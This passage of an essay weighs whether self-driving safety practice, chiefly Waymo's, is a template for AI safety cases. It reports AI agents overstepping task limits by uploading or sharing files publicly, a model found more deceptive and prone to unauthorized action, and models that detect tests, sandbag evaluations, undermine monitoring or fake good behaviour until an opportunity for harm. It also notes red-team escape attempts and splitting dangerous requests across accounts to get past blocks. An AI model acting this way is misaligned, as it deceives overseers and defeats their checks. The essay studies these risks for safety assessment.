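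Staged deployment helps most when each stage resembles the next. Employees' use of a model at OpenAI can show whether it exceeds its instructions during ordinary work, but employees are not trying to use it to steal data or build a weapon, so a million harmless tasks inside the company are weak evidence about public use. OpenAI partly fills this gap by having teams of its strongest models try to escape the systems that contain them.

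Reviewing individual incidents is even more useful for AI agents than for cars, because outsiders have no reliable incident rates for agents. OpenAI turned failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. As with Waymo's scenarios, engineers should set some incidents aside for the final check.

### Where the comparison breaks down

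Some of an agent's serious failures do have minor precursors. In October 2025, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to a hosting site so that it could cite the file in an answer. In April 2026, a group of agents told to use only local files shared them over the public internet. In both cases, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents went outside the limits of a task to complete it. These precursors are easier to recognize in hindsight, and outsiders could not have spotted them beforehand because OpenAI disclosed them only in September.

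Deliberate misuse may not be preceded by smaller incidents. A terrorist who uses a model to develop a pathogen would not cause smaller outbreaks first. A developer can count the dangerous requests it blocks, but the count leaves out requests from anyone who splits a project into innocent-looking questions and asks them from several accounts. Fewer blocked requests could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are getting through.

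Open-ended use also makes it harder to limit a frontier model to conditions its developer has evidence about. Waymo can avoid driving in snow until it has evidence about how its cars handle it. Buhl and colleagues expect that a frontier model will often have many users who can put it to almost any purpose. Its developer can forbid some uses, but has to recognize them to enforce the ban, and a skilled user can disguise one use as another.

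The biggest difference from a self-driving car is that an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Passing 10,000 safety tests without a failure would normally put a model's failure rate below 0.03%. If the model recognized 95% of them as tests, only the other 500 provide much evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognized all of them, the tests may provide no evidence of its behaviour in real use. Engineers can find out whether they have tuned a car's software too closely to its test scenarios by running new ones, but new tests don't solve the problem if a model can tell them from real work.

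In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sketched safety cases for future systems in a scenario where developers cannot rule out that a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities or undermines monitoring. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that would block further progress.

Field data come from real use rather than tests, so they help if a model merely behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. But Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that fakes good behaviour while it waits for a good opportunity to cause harm. Until then, its record would be as clean as a trustworthy model's, so a longer record would not help tell them apart. The developer would need other evidence, such as research into what the model represents internally, and Clymer and colleagues expect that this will probably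 require fundamental advances.

### Whether driving is a good template

Driving can serve as a template because its developers have turned general safety advice into working habits. Waymo has shown that a company can hold a release to written criteria, expand in stages, and recall software over a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra, after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Neither company needed a crash rate to make these decisions. Developers who wait for a perfect theory of AI safety will keep releasing models in the meantime, so they may as well adopt these habits now.

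The argument against applying this practice to other AI systems is that driving makes safety cases look stronger than they are. A model developer could copy Waymo's claims, committees and staged releases without a comparable record to support them. Readers who know that safety cases work for taxis might trust the document more than its evidence deserves. The danger is greatest when a developer cites a large number of trouble-free tasks, because that number resembles Waymo's mileage but puts a much weaker bound on risk.

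The objection is right about the evidence, but it doesn't justify rejecting the procedures. A developer loses little by recording a prediction before release, and can learn from a wrong prediction even if a correct one would prove little. But it would be a mistake to relax controls against misuse or hidden intentions because of a good record on minor failures, which has almost no bearing on those risks.

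AI companies could also publish the number of tasks their agents complete, by type and length, just as Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, and they could agree on which incidents to report. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety incidents to the U.S. government. Combined with task counts, those reports could give outsiders their first usable rates for common failures such as unauthorized actions.
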